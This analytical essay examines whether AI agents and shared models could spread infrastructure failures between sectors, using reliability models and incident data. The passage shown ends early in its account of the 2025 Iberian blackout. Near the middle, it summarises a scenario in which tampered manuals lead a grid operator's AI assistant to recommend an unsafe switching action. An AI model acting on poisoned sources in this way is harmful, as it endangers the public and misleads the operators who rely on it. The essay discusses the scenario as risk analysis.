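# AI agents and shared models as paths for infrastructure failures between sectors

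## The argument and the terms it needs

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. *Modeling and simulating critical infrastructures and their interdependencies* (Rinaldi, 2003) lists the usual examples: the electrical grid, oil and natural gas, telecommunications, transport, water, and banking and finance. Each of these is a sector, and an organisation that runs one system within it, such as a grid company or a bank, is an operator. Operators have mostly worked from their own control rooms with their own equipment. One argument, called the separation argument here, is that this separation kept past failures within one sector or operator, and that general-purpose AI would remove it once several sectors rely on the same models or hand work to the same software agents.

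A city might have a grid company, a bank and a mobile company. The grid company's staff watch voltages and power flows on screens in a control room. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects those readings from substations and carries commands back to the circuit breakers. SCADA is a form of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical machinery. The bank's payment software checks a balance, debits an account and sends an instruction to another bank or a clearing house, but it controls no machinery. Bank staff look for payments that have stuck or don't match. The mobile company's engineers work in an operations centre, where they watch the base stations and the core network and can restart equipment or move traffic remotely.

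A long blackout affects the bank because customers lose the signal they need to approve payments on their phones when the batteries at the base stations run out. A wrong setting in the grid company's control software cannot spread directly to the bank's ledger, since the two exchange no commands.

### Four kinds of dependency

A link of that sort, through which the state of one infrastructure affects another, is a dependency. If the effect runs both ways, it is an interdependency. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) provides the standard classification, which has four classes. The examples come from passages of the paper that Penn State World Campus reprints for a course on health care systems.

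- Physical: each infrastructure needs the material output of the other. A railway and a coal-fired power plant each supply something the other cannot run without.
- Cyber: the state of an infrastructure depends on information that reaches it through the information infrastructure. Power grids depend in this way on SCADA, and railways on the computers that manage the flow of railcars.
- Geographic: one local event can change the state of several infrastructures because they stand close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same road bridge. Traffic on the bridge has no effect on the current or the messages, but damage to the bridge can disrupt all three.
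- Logical: the state of one infrastructure depends on the other by some mechanism that is not physical, cyber or geographic. When petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads clog.

The logical class is the vaguest. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) tried to define it more precisely by tying it to human decisions. In their account, physical dependencies affect physical systems, cyber dependencies affect operations and control systems, and logical dependencies affect management. For example, when one company's risks rise, its prices rise too, and managers at another company change their plans. They complained that analysts tend to label such effects "human factors" and leave them out of their assessments. This omission matters more if software starts to make decisions that managers used to make.

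The classification also shows that separate control systems could have removed only the cyber links between sectors. Physical and geographic links would remain, since coal would still have to arrive by rail and the cable would still hang under the bridge.

### Foundation models and agents

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products are built. A water company's maintenance assistant and a bank's fraud screen may use the same model without either organization knowing that they share it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. It might read a fault report, query a database, order a part and change a setting.

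Much of the literature does not distinguish between AI agents and shared models, although they would do damage in different ways. A flaw in a shared model can hit several sectors at once without a failure in one causing a failure in another (a common-mode failure), whereas an agent with accounts at two operators could carry an error from one to the other (a propagated failure). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of civilisational risk, makes the same distinction and adds that correlated failures alone do not demonstrate a cascade, meaning a chain in which each failure causes the next.

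### The five premises

Spelled out, the separation argument runs as follows.

1. Past failures mostly stayed within one sector or operator.
2. They did so because control systems were separate.
3. AI agents and shared models will come to serve several sectors.
4. This opens paths that existing barriers do not stop.
5. Larger failures across sectors therefore become more likely.

The main barrier is segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts, then limiting and checking the traffic between them. The fifth line is strictly the conclusion, but it needs its own support because a new path can exist and rarely carry a failure. Published versions of the argument tend to defend one or two of the five lines and assume the rest.

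### Who makes the argument

The most systematic version comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), start from the claim that operators historically secured critical infrastructure on certain assumptions: bounded behaviour, segmented networks, stable procedures and decisions at human pace. Frontier AI, their term for large general-purpose systems including agents, challenges all of these. They sort the resulting risks into five "dimensions":

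- new capabilities for attackers and defenders;
- the routes by which bad data or compromised models get in;
- propagation across systems;
- the question of who is really in control when things go wrong;
- the capacity of organisations to respond.

Within each dimension, Thapa and colleagues separate what AI inherits from older technology, what it intensifies and what is new. For propagation, the inherited part is the ordinary cascade through dependencies. The intensified part is common-mode exposure, in which one upstream fault can reach every operator that uses the same model or supplier. The new parts are links between systems at the software layer, disturbances that spread at machine speed, and systems that adapt to one another during a disturbance. They also describe a "protective system paradox", in which AI meant to damp a disturbance makes it worse, for instance when neighbouring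 protection agents reinforce each other's reactions.

This sorting is useful because it shows how much of the problem is old. But the claim about speed is weaker than it looks. The review describes physical failures as spreading over hours and AI-mediated ones as spreading at "automation speed", and the only work it cites for this contrast is a paper on military cyber agents. Protective relays on power lines already act in fractions of a second without AI.

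Thapa and colleagues illustrate the framework with a transmission company that gives its staff an AI assistant for sorting incidents and planning maintenance. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. After someone tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. Protection settings change, stress on neighbouring systems rises, and other tools keep using the same wrong information. The scenario hardly needs an attacker, since an out-of-date manual could mislead the assistant in the same way. Thapa and colleagues also don't name a second sector, so the failure they describe could stay within electricity.

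From 250 records, the review kept 226 sources and coded 23 as bearing on propagation and 157 on new capabilities, though a source could count under several headings. It acknowledges that the propagation evidence is "comparatively sparse" and attributes this to the difficulty of observing and validating such cascades. That may be right, but the evidence would also be sparse if hardly any cascades had happened yet. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measure what people have published, not how often things fail.

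Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a policy version of the argument in *Load-Bearing*, published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. They describe AI as a technology that a few private companies control and that is becoming essential to running the grid, transport and communications. All three had warned in 2024 about a similar concentration among cloud providers. The dependence also runs the other way, because AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. This is an interdependency in the strict sense, and it is worrying because a power failure could take down the data centre whose model helps to manage the power. They expect people to have fewer chances to step in or reverse course as AI displaces human labour.

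Their comparison of two sectors gives less support to the separation argument. They write that when a model fails at a bank, someone may get an unneeded fraud alert, while a failure at an electric or water utility may leave people without power or water. The comparison shows that the same sort of fault does more harm in some sectors than in others, but no failure spreads from the bank to the utility. Their history even slightly weakens the argument. By their account, utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats since, so the separation that AI is supposed to remove had begun to disappear decades earlier.

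*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) uses the boldest wording. This expert assessment, written for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society, and dated December 2025, warns that building AI into infrastructure could let local disruptions set off cascades "across previously disconnected domains". It describes both mechanisms. Tight coupling lets a technical fault or an algorithm's error spread, and reliance on a few models and platforms exposes even unconnected sectors to correlated failures. Its subject is environmental harm, though, and only one short section covers infrastructure. It is a narrative literature review that uses six interviews as illustration, not as primary evidence. It gives no example of AI causing a cascade between sectors, and it assumes, without testing, that the domains were previously disconnected.

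Other recent statements are briefer. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots and other embodied AI in infrastructure, argues that an initial AI failure can cascade far beyond its origin because electricity and information technology often act as "escalation hubs". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Its report, as summarised in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), argues that the effects of a single attack on the AI stack could cascade across several industries.

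### Gartner's forecast

The prediction most likely to reach a general reader is narrower. In a press release of 12 February 2026, the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause could be a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, rather than a hacker. The release gives the example of a power network's forecasting model that misclassifies demand as instability and cuts off whole regions unnecessarily.

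The release gives no method and no probability, and does not say how large or how long an outage would count as a shutdown. The report behind it is for clients. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, made much the same complaint and added that infrastructure disruptions have rarely originated from AI errors alone. In its account the damage often comes from what surrounds the AI, such as automation nobody monitors, accounts with too many privileges and badly segmented networks. (The critics it quotes run security companies, so they have an interest too.)

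Even if Gartner's forecast came true, it would lend little support to the separation argument. A blackout caused by one grid company's misconfigured model would fulfill the forecast, but it would be a failure at one operator in one sector, and it might not affect any banks.

### What would count against each premise

Premise 1, that past failures mostly stayed within one sector, would be refuted by a count showing that a large share of them spread to others. Famous cases can't settle it either way, because "mostly" is a claim about proportions, and testing it requires counting ordinary failures too. There are already reasons to doubt the premise. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly opened their 2001 article with failures that had spread, including the 1998 loss of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite. Kotzanikolaou, Theoharidou and Gritzalis, in *Risk assessment of multi-order dependencies between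 critical ICT infrastructures*, report an empirical study by Van Eeten and colleagues which found that events caused by problems in another infrastructure were more common than people generally believed.

Premise 2 makes a causal claim, so evidence against it has to be about causes. Evidence that failures usually stopped because of spare capacity, backup batteries or staff who noticed in time would count against it, because joining the control systems would leave most of those defences in place, at least until someone cut back on them. Failures that stopped even though the control systems were connected would also count against it. A failure that crossed by a physical route while the control systems were separate would instead show that separation alone was not enough to stop every failure.

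Premise 3 is partly a forecast about adoption, and the evidence for that part is fairly good. Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial AI adoption is moving faster than security monitoring in operational environments. But adoption within each sector does not show that sectors will share models or agents. The premise would fail if operators settled on small, single-purpose models, or kept general-purpose models and agents well away from anything that matters to operations.

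The argument could still hold if companies buy from different suppliers. In November, University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a joint report with the insurer Zurich, which finds that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the systems can overlap in infrastructure, data and decision-making, so a company's several providers may still fail together.

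Engineers could test Premise 4 more directly than the other premises. They could give an agent realistic access at two operators, plant an error at the first, and see whether it reaches equipment or accounts at the second. If network boundaries, safety limits or human approval regularly stopped the error, the premise would be wrong for that kind of deployment. A shared model needs a different test, because two copies can make the same mistake without anything passing between the operators. That test would examine the barriers inside each operator, such as an independent alarm or a protective device that works regardless of the model's advice.

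Premise 5 could fail even if the other four held. Write $N$ for the number of serious failures that begin in some sector each year, $p$ for the share of them that spread to another sector, and $C$ for the number of shared-cause events that hit several sectors at once. The expected number of cross-sector failures in a year is then

$$N p + C.$$

The argument is about $p$ and $C$, but AI may also change $N$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that AI can help infrastructure services detect problems and respond to disruption. In an invented example, 100 failures occur each year and 2% of them spread, which gives two cross-sector failures. If better maintenance cut the 100 failures to 60 while new connections raised the share that spread to 3%, the total would fall to 1.8. One shared-model failure each year would then raise it to 2.8. The size of failures needs separate evidence, since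 fewer failures could still be worse ones. If cross-sector failures became neither more frequent nor larger over years of heavy AI use, that would count against premise 5.

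## Two ways several sectors can fail: a shared cause or a spreading one

In the expression $Np + C$, the first term counts propagated failures, where one system's failure causes another's. The second counts common-mode failures, where one cause disables several systems directly, not through one another. An observer often can't tell the two apart. If a city loses its power, card payments and mobile network on the same afternoon, one software flaw may have disabled all three, or the power failure may have disabled the other two.

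The terms vary between fields. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of a safety standard for vehicle electronics, uses "common cause failure" for the broad category and "common mode" for cases in which the parts also fail in the same way. One of its examples is a car that compares two temperature sensors and treats a gap of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift together, the car detects no fault. Two operators who compared their AI models' answers to check them would have the same problem if both used the same model.

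Some events fit neither definition. Kotzanikolaou and colleagues list a further type from Rinaldi's 2001 article, the escalating failure, in which a disruption in one infrastructure makes an independent disruption in another worse or longer. For example, a telephone outage could delay the crew repairing an unrelated burst water main, leaving the water off for longer.

### Timing, direction and the severed link

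Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, but it settles little about whether failures shared a cause or spread from one to another. NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, makes transmission companies classify their outages. Its *Transmission Availability Data System Data Reporting Instructions* (2025) define common-mode outages as ones that share an initiating cause, are not consequences of each other, and occur within cycles (fractions of a second) or seconds. A "dependent mode" outage results from another outage. NERC gives examples of both, and either event could be over in seconds. A tornado that knocks out two circuits on the same towers causes common-mode outages. If a wire on one circuit breaks and swings into the circuit beside it, the second outage is dependent.

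Slow events cause the opposite mistake, in which a shared cause is counted as spreading. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, grouped 14 years of line outages at a large North American utility purely by time. A gap of an hour or more started a new cascade, and within a cascade a gap of more than a minute started a new generation of outages. On average, each outage was followed by 0.13 further outages when the weather played no part, and 0.55 when it did. However, a storm keeps knocking down lines directly for hours, and the method counts each of those outages as a consequence of the one before. The average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms, compared with 1.1 otherwise. Dobson and colleagues therefore warn against attributing most of the increase to spreading through the network.

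A failure can only propagate along a dependency, so if nothing in the payment system depends on the water supply, a water failure can't have stopped the payments, even if the water failed first. Over many events, a consistent order, such as power failing before mobile, also hints at propagation. It doesn't prove it, because a shared cause can also produce a consistent order. For example, a storm that always arrives from the west will hit the western network first every time.

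The decisive test is whether the second system would have kept working if the link between the two had been cut just before the first one failed. If so, the failure propagated, but if the second system would have failed anyway, the link didn't matter. The hypothetical cut has to block the effects of the failure but leave normal service running, because a mobile base station with no electricity stops whether or not the grid has failed. For a base station, the test is therefore whether it would have stopped if its power had stayed on. Nobody can observe this directly, so investigators have to reconstruct it from engineering knowledge, simulate it, or look at similar base stations that had their own generators.

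*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a statistical link between failures is much weaker evidence. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* glossary defines failures as dependent when the probability of their happening together is not the product of their separate probabilities. That definition covers both shared causes and cascades, so a statistical link alone doesn't distinguish between them.

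Two of the utility's lines went out together at the start of 8.4% of outage events, whereas independent failures would have produced at most 0.2%, so the outages were certainly dependent. But 55% of these pairs were lines that met at one substation, compared with 2% of pairs drawn at random. Dobson and colleagues think a likely reason is that some substations disconnect two lines in response to a single fault. Such lines would fail together because of a shared cause, without one outage causing the other.

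### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design backup systems have long needed a number for shared causes, because two pumps are not much safer than one if the same fault stops both. Their usual tool is Fleming's beta-factor model, which according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. It splits the failure rate $\lambda$ of each component into independent failures and common-cause events that take down the whole group:

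$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{ind}} + \lambda_{\text{ccf}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_{\text{ccf}}}{\lambda}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is the fraction of a component's failures that come from the shared cause.

Take five sectors, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$, or once in ten billion years. Now let $\beta$ be 0.1. Each sector still has a total chance of about 1%, but 0.1% comes from an event that hits everyone and 0.9% from its own troubles. The chance that all five fail is

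$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^5 \approx 10^{-3},$$

or once in a thousand years. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, since the second is about $6 \times 10^{-11}$. A tenth of the failures has made the worst case ten million times more likely. Even with $\beta$ at 0.01 the chance would be about $10^{-4}$, a million times the independent figure.

The less extreme outcomes barely move.

| In one year | Independent | $\beta = 0.1$ |
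|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sectors that fail | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Chance that at least two fail | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| Chance that all five fail | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-3}$ |

The expected number stays the same because averages add up whether or not the failures are linked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about losses in general. Each operator also sees a 1% failure rate in both columns, so no operator could learn from its own record that it shares a cause with the others.

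However, the number $10^{-3}$ depends heavily on the assumption that a shared event always hits the whole group. The alpha-factor model drops this assumption. It defines $\alpha_j$ as the fraction of failures that involve exactly $j$ components, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains. The drawback is that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about the alphas.

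We also can't infer how often larger groups fail together from how often pairs do. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several failure models tuned to agree on every pair of components, and they still differ in how often larger groups fail at once. In the five-sector example, suppose that shared events hit only two sectors at a time, and that each pair has a 0.1% chance of such an event each year. Data on pairs alone would still give a $\beta$ of 0.1, but the probability of all five failing in the same year would be only about $10^{-7}$, ten thousand times less than before. So an estimate of how often two operators' models make the same mistake isn't enough to work out how often all the operators' models will make it together.

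### The branching model

Propagated failures need different mathematics, because their number depends on what each failure does next. The standard model is a branching process. Each failure (a "parent") causes a random number of further failures ("children"), which become parents in turn, until a generation has no children. If each failure causes $R$ others on average, one initial failure leads to $R$ failures in the next generation, $R^2$ in the one after, and so on. For $R$ below 1 the expected total, including the first failure, is

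$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

An $R$ of 0.5 gives a total of 2, and an $R$ of 0.8 gives 5. Raising $R$ from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the total to 10, so a small increase in the tendency to spread matters much more when $R$ is already close to 1. When $R$ is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value.

For the utility's lines, Dobson and colleagues measured an $R$ of 0.28 over all weather, which gives about 1.4 outages for each initial one. Of the 6,687 events, 84% stopped at the first generation. A simulation can also separate a shared cause from a cascade, since it computes every overload. In *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026), wind, the shared cause, removed an average of 1.32 lines across 20,000 simulated cases, and the cascade of overloads that followed removed another 8.58. If a single $R$ described that cascade, it would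 be about 0.87, far higher than anything in the utility's record, but the result applies to one simulated network.

The formula is only a rough approximation when there are few sectors. With five sectors and an $R$ of 0.8, it predicts an average of five failures, which would mean that every initial failure takes down all five sectors. That can't be right if a failure causes fewer than one other on average. The error arises because the formula assumes an unlimited number of things that can still fail. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, justify their version by arguing that each outage is one of many possible outages, each very unlikely. A grid with hundreds of lines roughly fits that description. But with five sectors, two failed ones will often threaten the same third, and each failure leaves fewer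 sectors that can still fail.

To see the size of the error, suppose each failed sector has the same independent chance of bringing down each of the other four. An $R$ of 0.8 then means a 20% chance for each.

| $R$ | Formula | Five sectors | Chance that one failure takes down all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.3 | 8% |

The formula is tolerable at 0.5 but too high by more than a factor of two at 0.8. It is still useful. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) argues that when data or computing power is limited, an approximate model of cascading is better than none. For sectors, $R$ is best read as a measure of whether spreading is getting easier, because the exact total is unreliable.

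A single $R$ also hides that some failures do more damage than others. Qi and colleagues replace it with a matrix whose entries give the average number of type-$j$ failures that one type-$i$ failure causes, and they suggest using it for links between power and communications, gas, water or transport. Suppose each failed substation disables 0.6 base stations on average, each failed base station disables 0.1 substations, and neither affects its own kind. One substation failure then leads to an expected 1.7 failures in total, and one base-station failure to about 1.2. The matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces $R$. In this example it is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.24$, so cascades die out quickly. If the base stations depended on the substations but not the other way round, the eigenvalue would be zero and the damage would stop after one step, because a cascade between two sectors needs dependence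 in both directions to keep going.

Filling in such a matrix is hard. Even simulated blackouts involved too many mechanisms for Qi and colleagues to tell which earlier outage had caused which later one, so they had to estimate the shares statistically.

### Hard cases

Suppose a supplier sends a faully model update to its customers over six hours. A bank's fraud screen breaks at nine, a freight company's scheduler at eleven and a water company's maintenance assistant at two. This is a common-mode failure, although on a timeline it looks like a cascade. The order comes from the supplier's rollout schedule, and cutting every link between the three customers would change nothing. The failures are too far apart to meet NERC's limit of a few seconds. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses a more flexible criterion, under which the failures must fall within a period short enough to put the system's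 task in doubt. Analysts often assume that everything breaks at the start, so Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*, built a model in which one cause produces staggered failures.

Thapa and colleagues classify shared models under propagation and write that one upstream compromise can "propagate simultaneously" across many deployments. The flaw does pass from the supplier to each customer, but no customer's failure causes another's, and the branching model describes failures that cause other failures.

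A cloud outage that stops many customers is harder to classify because the label depends on which systems one compares. The failure propagated from the provider to each customer, which would otherwise have kept working, but it was common-mode between any two customers. ISO allows for this, noting that a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common cause failure. Both labels are correct, but anyone adding up risks has to pick one for each event. An analyst who counts the provider as a sector with many children and also gives its customers a high $\beta$ counts the same outage twice.

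In the last case, a shared model's error in one sector raises the load on another. For example, a grid company and a water company might both use a forecasting model that underestimates demand in a heatwave. The grid company schedules too little generation and has to cut power to some pumping stations. The water company, relying on the same forecast, has let its tanks run low, and the taps run dry. Imagining the link between the two companies cut is no longer enough to separate the effect of the shared error from the effect of the power cut. An analyst also has to imagine that only the water company had a correct forecast.

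| Pumps keep their power | Water company has a correct forecast | What caused the water failure |
|---|---|---|
| Taps still go dry | Taps keep running | The shared error alone |
| Taps keep running | Taps still go dry | The power cut alone |
| Taps keep running | Taps keep running | Both together |
| Taps still go dry | Taps still go dry | Either would have been enough |

If both causes were necessary, neither label is adequate by itself. NERC has a category for such mixtures, the "common mode initiating" outage. In its example, lightning knocks out two circuits at once, a breaker on one of them fails, and that failure takes out two more circuits.

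### Why the remedies differ

A shared cause does damage only if something exposes several systems to it. The NRC therefore counts failures as common-cause only if they have both a single shared cause and a "coupling mechanism", such as the same design or the same maintenance crew. An operator can address either one. For an AI model, that could mean testing for the flaw, or ensuring that the grid company and the water company don't run the same model or install the same update on the same day. A firewall between the two companies would not prevent a common-cause failure. Against propagated failures, firewalls, batteries, full water tanks and limits on what an agent may change all help to keep $R$ low, but using a different model won't keep the water company's pumps running once the power is off.

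Whether to fund blocking links or removing the shared cause depends on the numbers. In this version of the five-sector example, the chance of a shared event is still 0.1%, and each sector has a 0.9% chance of a failure that starts there and may spread. With an $R$ of 0.8, spreading causes all five sectors to fail in about 0.37% of years, so blocking links would prevent more of these five-sector failures than removing the shared cause. With an $R$ of 0.5, the figure falls to about 0.08%, slightly less than the 0.1% from the shared cause.

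Safety assessments can easily cover one danger and miss the other. Vehicle engineers use the term "freedom from interference" for the absence of cascading failures that would violate a safety goal, and exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* stresses that common-cause failures are irrelevant to it. Two companies could therefore show that neither company's AI agent can disturb the other's equipment, even though both use the same faulty model. Some protections against one danger also increase the other. If the water company arranged to switch to the grid company's forecasts whenever its own model failed, it would be better protected against flaws in its own model but newly exposed to the grid company's errors.

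## Whether past failures stayed within one sector

The best count of failures for testing premise 1 comes from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, whose staff checked the news daily and recorded disruptions of critical infrastructure worldwide. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs et al., 2009) first analysed the database when it held more than 2,375 serious incidents. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs et al., 2010) analysed it again with a cut-off of June 2009, when it held more than 4,500.

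### How TNO collected the incidents

According to *Preparing for the Domino Effect in Crisis Situations* (Klaver, van Buul and colleagues, 2014), an incident qualifies for entry only if it disrupts a critical infrastructure and passes a threshold for the number of people affected, the damage or the environmental impact. A power cut, for instance, counts only if at least 10,000 customers lose their supply. For each service that failed, TNO's staff recorded the sector and organisation, the start and end times, the area, the threat, the consequences and the news source. They also recorded whether another service's failure had caused it, and whether the event had a common cause.

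The database separates propagated failures from common-mode ones, but the classification depends on what reporters wrote. If an article said that trains stopped because of a power cut, the database recorded the stoppage as a cascade, and nobody checked whether the trains would have run with the power on.

A rail accident in Baltimore in July 2001, described by Klaver and colleagues, shows how much the coding of failures can matter. A freight train carrying acid derailed in a tunnel under the city centre, and the fire brigade let it burn, unaware that a water main, fibre-optic cables and a power cable ran through the same tunnel. The main burst, and the firefighters lost their water supply. The fibres melted, which noticeably slowed internet traffic around the world, and more than 1,200 buildings lost power. One could record this as a rail accident that spread to three other sectors, or as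 a fire that hit three sectors at once. The choice doesn't affect the number of failures, but it changes the share counted as cascades.

### How often failures spread

In the 2009 analysis, Luiijf and colleagues counted 1,749 failures in Europe. Of these, 1,017 (58%) neither caused another failure nor resulted from one. The other 42% began or continued a cascade, including 501 failures (29% of the total) that resulted from another failure.

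Premise 1 is about how often a failure spreads once it has begun, which the 29% figure doesn't quite measure. Excluding the 501 failures that another failure caused leaves 1,248, of which 231 (19%) caused at least one more. That is a rough value for $p$ in the expression $Np + C$. It is probably too high for failures between sectors, because the database links services, and two services can belong to the same sector. For example, a fault at a gas supplier that stops a power station would count as a cascade, even though both are in the energy sector.

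The same numbers give a value for $R$ in the branching model:

$$R = \frac{501}{1749} \approx 0.29.$$

Each initial failure therefore led to about 1.4 failures in total, almost the same number as Dobson and colleagues found for power lines. The match is a coincidence, since power lines and whole services fail in different ways, but $R$ is far below 1 in both cases.

### Where cascades began and how far they went

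Of the 268 failures that caused others, 146 began in energy and 84 in telecommunications and the internet. Only 19 began in transport, but transport had 128 failures that started elsewhere. One began in financial services, which had 26 that started elsewhere. Klaver and colleagues report that 85% of commonly occurring cascades start in energy or telecommunications.

Expert interviews also identified electricity and telecommunications as the most influential sectors. In an Italian study by Setola and colleagues, which Klaver and colleagues summarise, specialists estimated how well their own sector would work if each of the others failed, for periods ranging from under an hour to two days. They expected dependence to grow with the length of the outage, so a two-day failure can disrupt sectors that a two-hour failure of the same service would not.

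*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), the most cited paper on the database, found that cascades were not rare but followed a few one-way paths from energy and telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. This pattern was simpler than the intricate web theorists had expected, in which almost anything could bring down anything else. Much of the theory is about two-way failures, usually illustrated by the Italian blackout of 2003, but these hardly appeared. Klaver and colleagues report that common cascades seldom went beyond two or three steps, though they add that this holds only for what the press could observe and report.

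A short cascade can affect many sectors. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a telephone failure in Rome in 2004. A broken pipe flooded an important telecommunications site. Water kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. The equipment then overheated because engineers had to shut down the cooling plant for repairs. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, ticketing and baggage services. Banks and post offices had delays, and a news agency had trouble sending data. The power distributor ACEA lost SCADA monitoring and control. The telecommunications failure caused each of these disruptions directly, without another sector failing in between.

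ACEA's part in this counts against the separation argument, because its staff could no longer monitor their grid even though nobody had joined its control systems to the telephone company's. ACEA had its own control room, but the signals between that room and its equipment travelled over the telephone company's network. Stergiopoulos and colleagues list no resulting power cut, so the failure reached the electricity sector's controls but apparently not its customers.

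Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that their findings undermine the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. A count of failures can't support a conclusion that strong, because it gives the same weight to a station that closed for an hour as to a region that lost its water for a week. If a few large events do most of the harm, the typical cascade may be a poor guide to how much oversight is worth paying for.

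A newer dataset supports this objection. *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* (Bahmani, 2026) compared 43 disasters from 1980 to 2025 in which an initial hazard or accident set off further failures. Their severity depended less on the length of the chain than on which functions failed and how the disruption moved through the systems that relied on them, so a short chain that disables hospitals can be worse than a longer one that doesn't. However, the review can't show how often failures spread, because Bahmani excluded events without further failures. Bahmani also acknowledges the use of a single reviewer for screening as a limitation.

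### Whether the old counts still apply

The counts above are from 2009, before most companies ran their software in the cloud or many people paid by phone. Luiijf and Klaver of TNO have since drawn lessons from the incident data in *Analysis and lessons identified on critical infrastructures and dependencies* (2021). In a separate book chapter, *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, they argue that the risk to society from cascades and common causes is increasing. Private operators now weigh risks to their own business more than risks to society. Infrastructure depends more on information technology, sometimes in unnoticed ways, such as a power grid's need for precise time signals. Citizens and businesses have no fallback for a long outage over a large area.

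These are reasons to expect more spreading, not measurements of it. But they come from people who spent years recording how rarely cascades went far, and so did not look only at disasters. They also point out that a vulnerability in a popular product can expose many organisations at once, a danger absent from the typical cascade from energy or telecommunications. Their example is a flaw in Citrix software that led the Dutch national cyber security centre to issue a warning. Shared vulnerabilities like this would add to $C$ without changing $p$.

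### How far to trust the data

News reports cover failures selectively, which biases the result in both directions. The 10,000-customer threshold leaves out small power cuts, most of which probably affect nobody outside the neighbourhood. If, for every failure in the database, there were ten smaller ones that caused no others, the share of initial failures that caused another would fall from 19% to less than 2%.

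However, reporters miss knock-on effects. Klaver and colleagues give the example of a maintenance engineer who is delayed because a mobile phone doesn't work, a dependency that no newspaper would report. If journalists had overlooked a further failure in half of the 1,017 cases that seemed to stand alone, the share would rise to 59%, and premise 1 would be false even for serious failures. That would be a lot to overlook, since the database covers large disruptions, but the data don't rule it out.

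Other teams might also have counted differently. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), a survey of research methods, notes that scholars have no standard way to collect data on failures between infrastructures. Some use newspapers, while others use official inquiries or operators' own records. Operators may know the cause of a failure without ever telling the press.

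If a kind of disaster never appears among 4,500 incidents, its true frequency could still be as high as about 1 in 1,500 (the 95% upper confidence limit). At a thousand serious disruptions a year worldwide, that would mean one such disaster every 18 months. The database can therefore support a claim about what usually happens, but it provides little evidence about the worst case, and past records may not predict new kinds of disaster at all.

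### Three large failures

Large events need separate treatment for this reason. The three below are not a random sample, and they are famous partly because they reached so far, so they can't be used to estimate $p$. They are useful because investigators have reconstructed them in detail.

| Event | Where it began | Duration | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Electricity | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | More than 50 million live in the area |
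| Rogers outage, July 2022 | Telecommunications | About 26 hours | More than 12 million customers |
| Texas failures, February 2021 | Electricity and gas | Up to four days without power | More than 4.5 million without power; more than 14 million with water problems |

#### The Iberian blackout

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. The cascade ended about 90 seconds later, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Spain had lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the entire load on both national grids.

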